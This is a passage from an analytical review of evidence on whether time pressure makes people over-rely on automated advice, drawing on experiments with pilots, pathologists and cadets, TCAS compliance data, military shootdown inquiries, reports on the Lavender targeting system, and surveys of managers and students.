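Salatino and colleagues recruited 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure but holding back might lead to allied deaths. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and in half of the blocks an AI made a recommendation after they had looked at the scenario.

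Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that justified an attack, 2% of those that did not, and 60% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report that the type of scenario affected these percentages. They report no effect of any other factor, including the time limit and the AI.

This neither demonstrates over-reliance nor rules it out, because the attack rate is a poor measure of whether people follow advice. Suppose people working alone attack in 60% of the dilemmas, and the AI also recommends attacking in 60%, though not always the same ones. The attack rate would then be 60% whether people ignored the AI completely or obeyed it every time. Measuring reliance would require comparing each decision with the recommendation that the participant had seen.

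Even that comparison would not reveal over-reliance in the dilemmas, because nobody can say which advice is wrong in them. The clear scenarios have right answers, and people made very few mistakes in them, so if the AI ever gave wrong advice there, people seldom followed it. The attack analysis also seems to have left out some participants, since the reported statistics imply a sample of about 28.

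Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI and when they had less time. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had 4, and this drop was clearest in the dilemmas.

Salatino and colleagues connect the drop in felt responsibility under time pressure with over-reliance. However, the averages include decisions that people made without any AI, and the researchers report no sign that time pressure reduced responsibility more when the AI was present. People may feel less responsible for a hurried decision because they can blame the deadline. If so, a deadline could make failure a little less frightening, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation that time pressure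 increases fear and fear increases reliance. The difference is only 2.4 points on a 200-point scale, though, and nobody asked the participants whether they were afraid.

### Pilots with the wrong diagnosis

A wrong recommendation can do far more harm in an aircraft than in a task with a small bonus. Ice on the wing or the tailplane can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall require nearly opposite responses. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and reducing the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other may make the stall worse.

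Pilots also have little evidence of their own about icing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But they cannot see the tail from the cockpit, and at night they may not see much of the wing.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two kinds of decision aid for pilots dealing with icing. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. The information was right 70% of the time. The study varied when the icing began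 and how familiar it was, but did not compare longer and shorter deadlines.

Right information improved on having no aid, and wrong information left pilots worse off than if they had none. Bragg and colleagues give the figures for stalls:

| Information from the aid | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Right | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

If these rates applied to every approach, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls on about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%). Pilots would have been safer without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it.

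The figures also suggest that trained people followed wrong advice more often than the novices in the face-matching experiment did. Pilots avoided a stall on 70% of approaches without an aid but on only 11% with wrong information, so the wrong information seems to have caused stalls on about five in six of the approaches they would otherwise have flown safely. In the face-matching experiment, people gave up about 40% of their right answers when the aid was wrong. But the pilots had not formed an answer before the aid's information appeared, and some may have stalled because the conflicting evidence delayed them, even if they never accepted what the aid showed. The reported stall rate with wrong information, 88.89%, is eight in nine, so it may also come from only a small number of approaches.

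Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display and when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. A status display shows only where the ice is supposed to be, so the pilot still has to work out what to do and may notice an inconsistency while doing so, whereas a command removes that step. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggested that status displays may be better for dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

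Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, qualified this a year later. They suggested that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, even though the response will sometimes be wrong. Some invented stall rates show how the choice can depend on time:

| Display | Stalls when the information is right | Stalls when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 10% | 90% |
| Status, with time to think | 20% | 60% |
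| Status, with little time | 35% | 60% |

On these figures, the command display is better for a pilot with time to think only if the aid is right more than 75% of the time, but for a pilot with little time the threshold is about 55%. With a 70% reliable aid, the status display therefore leads to fewer stalls than the command display when the pilot has time (32% against 34%) but more when the pilot is rushed (43% against 34%). Time pressure can make the command display the better choice even though it causes more over-reliance. A designer would need to know how much less useful a status display becomes under a shorter deadline, which Sarter and Schroeder did not measure.

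### Aviators with four jobs at once

Someone who has to do several tasks at once can be short of time even if no single task has a deadline. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied this with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes, the aviators simultaneously followed a moving target, managed resources, answered radio calls and watched for system faults.

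Ranes and colleagues let participants hand any of these tasks over to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance slipped. The automation then did the task, so this is a study of delegation more than of advice. The researchers made the automation 70% or 90% accurate and varied the order of easy and hard periods, but they did not vary the time allowed for a decision.

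Neither accuracy nor the order of difficulty significantly changed how long the aviators left the automation on. The difficulty result is weak evidence, because the second sequence of levels (9, 3, 9, 6, 9) was only 20% harder on average than the first (3, 9, 6, 9, 3). The lack of response to accuracy is more worrying, because people who rely on a 70% accurate machine as much as on a 90% accurate one are not adjusting to its quality. However, five minutes may have been too short to notice the difference, particularly while doing three other tasks.

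The aviators rated their workload higher when they accepted a prompt (20.8 on average) than when they did not (15.9). This fits the idea that people hand work to a machine when they run short of time. However, Ranes and colleagues did not create the difference in workload, and something else may have both raised it and led the aviators to accept the prompt, such as a run of radio calls that made one job feel hopeless. Accepting help with an overloaded job is also quite different from accepting a wrong answer.

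Aviators handed over some tasks unprompted more often than others. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but radio calls and system faults in only about 25 each. Resource management and target tracking both need constant attention, which leaves the least time for other work.

Using the automation improved performance by about one point in the task score for every extra 10% of the time it was on, but it did not make the work feel easier. The aviators may have kept watching the automation while it worked, in which case handing over a job freed less of their time than one might expect. Their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. Similarly, the stressed military personnel in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment reported more trust in their AI partners but did not rely on them more overall.

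### Pathologists and the 25% line

Unlike most of these simulations, the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used working professionals, varied the time limit, and compared each person's judgement with the advice. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Participants gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight when they had a ten-second countdown for each image (0.54 against 0.48).

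Rosbach and colleagues also looked at the mistakes that matter for treatment. One common method of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They counted a right judgement as "overturned" by wrong advice if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate, made two weeks after the first, were both on the wrong side.

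| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Influence of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Influence of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Right judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The rows on influence come from the statistical model that predicts the final estimate. They show that the AI had less influence than the expert's own first estimate, but nearly as much under time pressure.

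Each condition had only 19 overturned judgements, so the true rate under time pressure could be anywhere from about four percentage points lower to four points higher than without it, a wide range for a rate of 7%. That rate is also a share of all 280 assessments. In most of them the AI could not have overturned a correct judgement, because its advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the experts must have given way in more than 7% of the cases where they could have.

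Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, since the average error in them rose by 8.4 points. They only described the 38 cases and ran no statistical test. If the cases were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so chance could easily have produced the rise. The cases do not establish that hurried experts ended up closer to a bad estimate, though it would make sense if they did.

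As with the weight of advice, unsteady estimates may explain some of these changes. An expert whose estimate would have drifted from 28% to 23% without any advice will seem to have been misled if the AI said 20%. Such drift may also explain some of the 29 cases in which right advice seemed to correct a wrong judgement. Taken at face value, the AI reduced people's average error but pushed them over the 25% line in the wrong direction more often than in the right one.

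The experts distinguished between better and worse advice. The AI's influence was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that gap would appear even if they had ignored the AI, because a second look tends to improve a poor first estimate, which brings it closer to an accurate AI figure. Rosbach and colleagues pooled all the images for this comparison, so it does not show whether hurried experts were worse at telling good advice from bad.

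Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* whether the same 28 experts followed the AI more closely when it repeated their own mistakes. They did, but this tendency was weaker under time pressure, although the experts relied on the AI more overall. The researchers had expected time pressure to make people favour advice that agreed with them. Hurried experts may have spent less effort comparing the AI's figure with their own opinion. If so, they would be less likely to have their own mistakes reinforced by the AI, but also less likely to resist its advice when only the AI was wrong.

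The weight participants gave the AI's advice fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. It rose by the same amount under time pressure. More experienced participants may have relied less on the advice because their own estimates were better. Only two participants had less than 5 years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

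The limit of ten seconds per image also put fairly mild pressure on the pathologists, who normally make these estimates quickly. It raised their unaided error by less than two points. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a pathology laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a time limit on each one.

### Showing the aid's reasoning or its confidence

If hurried people rely too much on automated advice because checking it takes too long, a display that makes checking quicker should help. Researchers call this quality transparency. In the vehicle task, the less transparent display showed the weight given to fuel, time and discoverability. The more transparent display also showed how the aid made its calculations, which conditions they included, and the predicted effects of those conditions on both vehicles.

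Tatasciore and Loft found that with the fuller display, people used the advice more accurately, trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. But cutting the deadline from 25 to 12 seconds still did harm, and the fuller display did not reduce that harm. The display was probably worth having at either speed, since hurried people who saw the aid's reasoning should still have done better than hurried people who did not.

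One possible reason is that transparency and haste affected different kinds of mistake. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display in that experiment mainly helped people accept correct advice, and helped them less in rejecting wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid overall. If haste mainly made people miss the aid's errors, a display that mainly increases acceptance would do little to offset that.

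People may even rely on a clear explanation of the aid's reasoning instead of checking its advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants in a similar vehicle task could pay to verify the advice with a calculator. Greater transparency made them use the calculator less without making their decisions more accurate. When more money was at stake, they checked more and rejected more wrong advice. This agrees with Kruglanski and Freund's finding that fear of being wrong keeps people thinking, and suggests that concern about mistakes can reduce over-reliance when people have a way to check.

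Other results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues describe one experiment in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In another, it helped people reject wrong advice from an aid of low reliability but not from a highly reliable one, perhaps because people saw no need to read the reliable aid's reasons closely. This may limit the practical value of transparency, since organisations are most likely to install reliable aids. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) adds that the benefit may depend on how well people can control their attention, which could matter more when there is little time to read.

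Another option is to display the aid's confidence, which users can read at a glance. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, returned to the icing problem and gave pilots continual updates on the system's confidence. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, these pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many said they had simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low. This is quick and avoids some over-reliance, but it also rejects correct advice given with low confidence.

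Tatasciore and colleagues found much the same in the vehicle task, where a label described the aid as either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label showed lower confidence, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the label did not improve overall accuracy. People also took longer on those missions. They had enough time to do so with a 25-second limit, but with 12 seconds many would have had no time for the extra checking.

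A warning to be careful has the same drawback, because an operator can follow it only if there is enough time. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes a version of the vehicle task that detected misplaced trust and told participants to take their time and check the display carefully. In the icing simulator, a pilot who took longer to check might have stalled before finishing.

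## Accident reports, operating records and surveys

Accident reports, operating records and surveys of working people cover decisions that, unlike those made in a simulator, had real consequences, and the people making them usually had years of training. These sources lack a comparison, because nobody can know what the same crew would have decided about the same radar contact with ten minutes to spare. A record may therefore show that a hurried person followed or ignored a machine's advice, but not whether the hurry was the reason.

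Hindsight and missing data make accident reports harder to interpret. Investigators know how an accident ended, so a clue that the crew overlooked can seem more obvious than it was at the time. Inquiries also follow disasters, so they leave out the many occasions when a hurried operator made the same kind of decision and nothing went wrong.

### Five seconds to climb or descend

Airliners carry a system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If one comes too close, the pilots get a resolution advisory, an instruction such as climb, descend or level off. The advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic. Pilots must respond to the first advisory within 5 seconds and to any later one within 2.5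 seconds, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). They must obey an advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft, but they are physically able to ignore it.

The rule is strict because pilots have no time to check. They can't be sure that the aircraft they see is the one that set off the advisory, or know what its crew will do next. Bloomberg reported that in 2002 a Russian crew over Germany followed a controller's instruction to descend although their TCAS advisory was to climb. The crew of a DHL cargo jet was also descending, in response to its own TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

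Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace to see how pilots had responded to 1,176 advisories. They scored the responses in two ways. Method A asks whether the aircraft has reached the vertical speed that the advisory requires, give or take 300 feet per minute. Method B also allows for the time an aircraft needs to change direction. It gives the pilot 5 seconds to react and then assumes a steady acceleration, so for an instruction to climb, the expected vertical speed after 8 seconds is

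$$v_8 = v_0 + 3 \times 483 - 300$$

Here *v*₀ is the vertical speed in feet per minute when the advisory appears, negative for descent. The number 483 is the change in that speed each second. The pilot counts as following the advisory if the aircraft reaches *v*₈ or a climb of 1,200 feet per minute, whichever is less demanding.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to climb. Eight seconds later, Method B counts the pilot as following the instruction even if the aircraft is still descending at 350 feet per minute, whereas Method A requires a climb of 1,200 feet per minute. After 12 seconds, both methods require a climb of 1,200 feet per minute.

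| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, after 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| Followed, after 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Right direction but too weak, after 8 seconds | – | 31.4% |
| Right direction but too weak, after 12 seconds | – | 28.4% |

The rise under Method A could therefore come from aircraft needing time to change direction, without any pilots changing their minds. (The 12-second figure also leaves out advisories that ended sooner.)

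How often pilots disobey advisories depends heavily on the definition. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report that pilots did not follow, or flew opposite to, 58% of advisories under Method A. This method counts an advisory as not followed even if the aircraft is moving in the right direction but has not reached the required vertical speed. Under Method B, at least 86% of pilots were responding in the right direction after 8 seconds, though many responded too weakly. A pilot who climbs too slowly has accepted the advice but carried it out badly, which most laboratory measures would count as reliance.

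Pilots complied least with instructions to climb or descend, and full compliance with these never exceeded 33% under either method. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business pilots. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends Method B and planned to add measures based on it, from 2025, to the flight data that airlines share. These data should eventually measure compliance more precisely than radar does.

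Compliance looks higher in American figures from 2012. Pilots complied with 65 to 70% of the advisories that called for a manoeuvre, according to NBAA (2012), the US business aviation association. But US guidance let pilots disregard an advisory if they definitely had the other aircraft in sight, and the two sets of figures may define compliance differently.

### Why pilots do not follow an advisory

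Radar data don't show why a pilot didn't follow an advisory. For its 2017 study, EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots from 90 countries, and 1,387 of them had received an advisory in the previous five years. About 15% of those 1,387 pilots reported not following one, and EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots fail to follow about 11% of all advisories. This estimate is far below the radar figures, perhaps because pilots who climb too slowly remember following the instruction.

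Pilots gave 131 reasons for not following an advisory. In 45% of cases they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In 15% the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. Only 5% said they had not trusted the system, and 4% said a controller had told them something different. EUROCONTROL judged that pilots might have had a legitimate reason in about 38% of the cases.

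The most common reason fits the theory that people under time pressure keep their first answer. A pilot who is watching another aircraft has formed a judgment about it before the advisory sounds, and can act on that judgment without distrusting TCAS in general. This often does no harm. In US radar data, about half of all advisories came while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. But pilots can't tell whether an advisory was needed until afterwards.

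The survey also allows a rough comparison of pilots who had more and less time to prepare. TCAS usually gives a traffic advisory, a warning without an instruction, before it tells the pilots what to do. The reported counts give these rates:

| Circumstances | Advisories | Not followed, or not followed precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory beforehand | 922 | 13% |
| No traffic advisory | 235 | 16% |
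| Instruction stayed the same | 762 | 12% |
| Instruction changed | 239 | 18% |
| Above 3,000 feet | 869 | 9% |
| Below 3,000 feet | 188 | 34% |

Pilots without a warning followed the advisory slightly less often, the opposite of what we would expect if surprise made people defer to the machine. But the difference could easily be due to chance. If the reports are independent, the data are compatible with pilots without a warning following the advisory anywhere from about 2 percentage points more often to 8 points less often.

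The difference for changed instructions is larger, and pilots have only half as long to respond to them. However, a pilot's failure to respond could be what caused the change, because TCAS can reverse its instructions when it detects that one aircraft is not responding correctly. The large difference at low altitude also has several possible causes, since pilots near the ground more often have other traffic in sight and may have good reason not to descend.

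None of these records isolates fear. Nobody asked the pilots how frightened they were, and even if asked, a pilot who ignored an advisory without harm may remember being calmer than they were.

### Two crews that fired on the wrong aircraft

Accident inquiries examine single decisions much more closely. While pursuing Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the crew mistook the airliner, which did not answer their radio challenges, for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack.

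The ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, had the right information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the first official account said the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing inside the corridor. The crew also remembered seeing a Mode II identification signal, which military aircraft use. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, no console had shown Mode II, and all had shown Mode III, which civilian aircraft also use.

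Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of data had played a major part in the downing. Once crew members believed that an F-14 was approaching, they seem to have interpreted later readings to fit that belief. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

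This resembles the freezing that Kruglanski and Freund described, in which people stop considering evidence that doesn't fit. But investigators inferred the stress afterwards, partly from the mistakes it was supposed to explain. A 1992 thesis in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, a collection of declassified documents, emphasises organisational and contextual factors instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Pentagon officials planned to address more than one cause by modifying the displays and testing operators psychologically.

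Aegis gave the *Vincennes* crew data, not a recommendation, and the crew overlooked or misread what it displayed. The error was closer to under-reliance than over-reliance, although people who misread a display may believe that they are relying on it.

Nearly the reverse error occurred in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air defence system classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft did not answer the electronic check that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did little to prepare them for false alarms.

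The inquiry also concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. In this dynamic decision, more time would probably have brought better advice. But the crew believed a missile was coming towards them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

Haste was only one of several causes. The British inquiry also cited the broad criteria by which Patriot recognised missiles, the probable failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, and the crew's poor links to other units. In April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system again mistook an aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and recommended more human control. It also noted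 that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, so even a very rare failure could cause a friendly-fire death.

The two kinds of accident show that people short of time can disregard correct data and accept a wrong classification. They do not show which error people are more prone to, and counting more accidents would not settle it. Suppose a system is right in 9,900 of 10,000 emergencies, and crews reject 1% of its right advice and accept half of its wrong advice. If every such error causes an accident, investigators will find 99 accidents from under-reliance and 50 from over-reliance, even though the crews miss half of the system's mistakes.

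### Twenty seconds to approve a target

Time can also run short because an organisation wants more decisions. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to him anonymously. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the article, officers knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong, and some described constant pressure to produce more targets.

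The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine targets independently and verify that each met the requirements of international law. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch concluded that the military's digital tools appeared to use faulty data and inexact approximations, and might increase the risk to civilians. Its assessment drew on public statements, published material, journalism and interviews, but did not independently document how long target reviews took. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that much about the tools remained secret.

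A 20-second review does not by itself prove that the reviewer accepted the system's advice uncritically. People usually need only five or six seconds to compare two faces, and an analyst might approve a target quickly after colleagues have spent hours on the evidence. What the reviewers checked matters more than how long they took. If the officer's account is accurate, confirming that a target was male could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a male civilian, however long the check took.

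To measure over-reliance, investigators would need to know which identifications were wrong and how many of those the reviewers rejected. To measure the effect of time pressure, they would also need similar cases that reviewers had longer to consider. They could not measure either from the number of approved strikes, and the same is true of the cadets' decisions to attack in the drone experiment.

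### Managers looking back on a deadline

Surveys cover ordinary working decisions that nobody investigates. Maule and Summers asked 220 experienced professionals, mostly managers, to describe a recent decision they had made under time pressure, such as whom to hire or how much to bid for a job. They could analyse 209 of the responses. The respondents then rated how they had coped, how they had felt, and how the decision compared with similar ones made without time pressure.

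Managers most often worked longer and concentrated on the most important information. They relied on intuition less often, and worked faster or involved other people less often still, at about equal rates. They seldom ignored or renegotiated the deadline. Managers who filtered information more also tended to speed up more (a correlation of 0.38). Earlier laboratory research had found that people tended to do one or the other, but a manager with a week can combine methods more easily than a student with 15 seconds.

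Maule and Summers used the survey to examine the distinction between challenge and hindrance, which is similar to appraisal theory's distinction between challenge and threat. Challenge meant that managers thought the time pressure had improved their decision, confidence or control. Hindrance meant that they had far too little time, felt more pressured and had to work harder.

| Correlation with | Challenge | Hindrance |
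|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings, such as tension | −0.39 | 0.23 |
| Positive feelings, such as energy | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Relying on intuition | −0.18 | No significant correlation |
| Involving other people | No significant correlation | 0.15 |

Challenge and hindrance were only weakly correlated (−0.16), so the same deadline could feel like both. Hindrance had a correlation of 0.23 with negative feelings and so accounts for about 5% of their variation, which means people could be short of time without becoming very upset.

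The survey had no questions about decision aids. Its closest measure to reliance on advice, in the last row, is how much managers involved others. Managers who felt more hindered involved others slightly more, but hindrance accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and delegating work to a colleague is different from accepting a machine's recommendation.

Managers also reported more negative feelings (averaging 5.20) and more positive feelings (5.35) than usual on nine-point scales. Maule and Summers compared these averages with a midpoint of 4. If the scales ran from 1 to 9, the midpoint would be 5, and the rise in negative feelings would just miss significance, while the rise in positive feelings would remain significant.

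Memory is a larger problem than the scale. A manager whose decision turned out well may recall the deadline as energising, while one who regrets the decision may remember panic and blame the lack of time. The outcome could therefore have shaped the feelings they remember, even if those feelings did not influence the decision. Maule and Summers warn that their correlations do not establish the direction of cause.

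### Anxious students and generative AI

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation under pressure*, studied something closer to the proposed chain, in which time pressure leads to fear and fear leads to reliance. They analysed 1,157 survey responses from graduate students at Chinese universities. The students rated their time pressure, anxiety about research and dependence on generative AI, and how much they expected it to improve their work.

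Liu and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which divides the association between two things into parts that might pass through others. For anxiety, it multiplies two numbers, the increase in anxiety that goes with more time pressure and the increase in dependence that goes with more anxiety among students with similar time pressure. The total association is the sum of the indirect paths and whatever remains:

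$$0.393 = 0.162 + 0.108 + 0.123$$

The first number on the right is the path through anxiety, which makes up 41% of the total. The second is the path through expecting AI to help, which makes up 27%. Neither path explains the remaining 0.123. These figures fit the idea that students short of time turn to AI partly because they are anxious and partly because they expect it to help.

The survey results also fit other explanations. Students who depend heavily on AI may learn less, become anxious about unfinished work and then feel short of time. Or a difficult thesis may cause the dependence, anxiety and time pressure. The students answered questions about all three in the same survey, so their answers don't show which came first.

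Calculating an indirect effect can't establish the direction of causation, because the analyst has to assume a direction first. Suppose time pressure and anxiety correlate at 0.5, anxiety and dependence also at 0.5, and time pressure and dependence at 0.25. If the analyst assumes that time pressure leads to anxiety and anxiety to dependence, the indirect effect is 0.25, which accounts for the entire association between time pressure and dependence. If the analyst assumes the reverse order, from dependence through anxiety to time pressure, the indirect effect is also 0.25.

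Self-report can also inflate the associations. Some people agree with almost any statement, so they score high on every scale. The scales for anxiety and time pressure may also overlap, since all four anxiety questions concerned unfinished research tasks. Only one, about students' worry that they might not complete the work successfully, comes close to fear of failure. The others were about frustration, restlessness and complaints about strict assessment.

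The two motives were also hard to separate. When Liu and colleagues grouped students with similar answers, about 40% had both high anxiety and high expectations of AI. Only 8% had high expectations without being particularly anxious.

Dependence in this survey is also different from over-reliance. Liu and colleagues counted functional use, such as using AI to work more efficiently, as part of dependence, and did not treat a high score as necessarily harmful. A student who uses AI every day and checks everything could score higher than one who uses it once and copies a made-up reference. The survey did not measure how often students accepted wrong output, so even if time pressure increases their dependence, it may not make them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.
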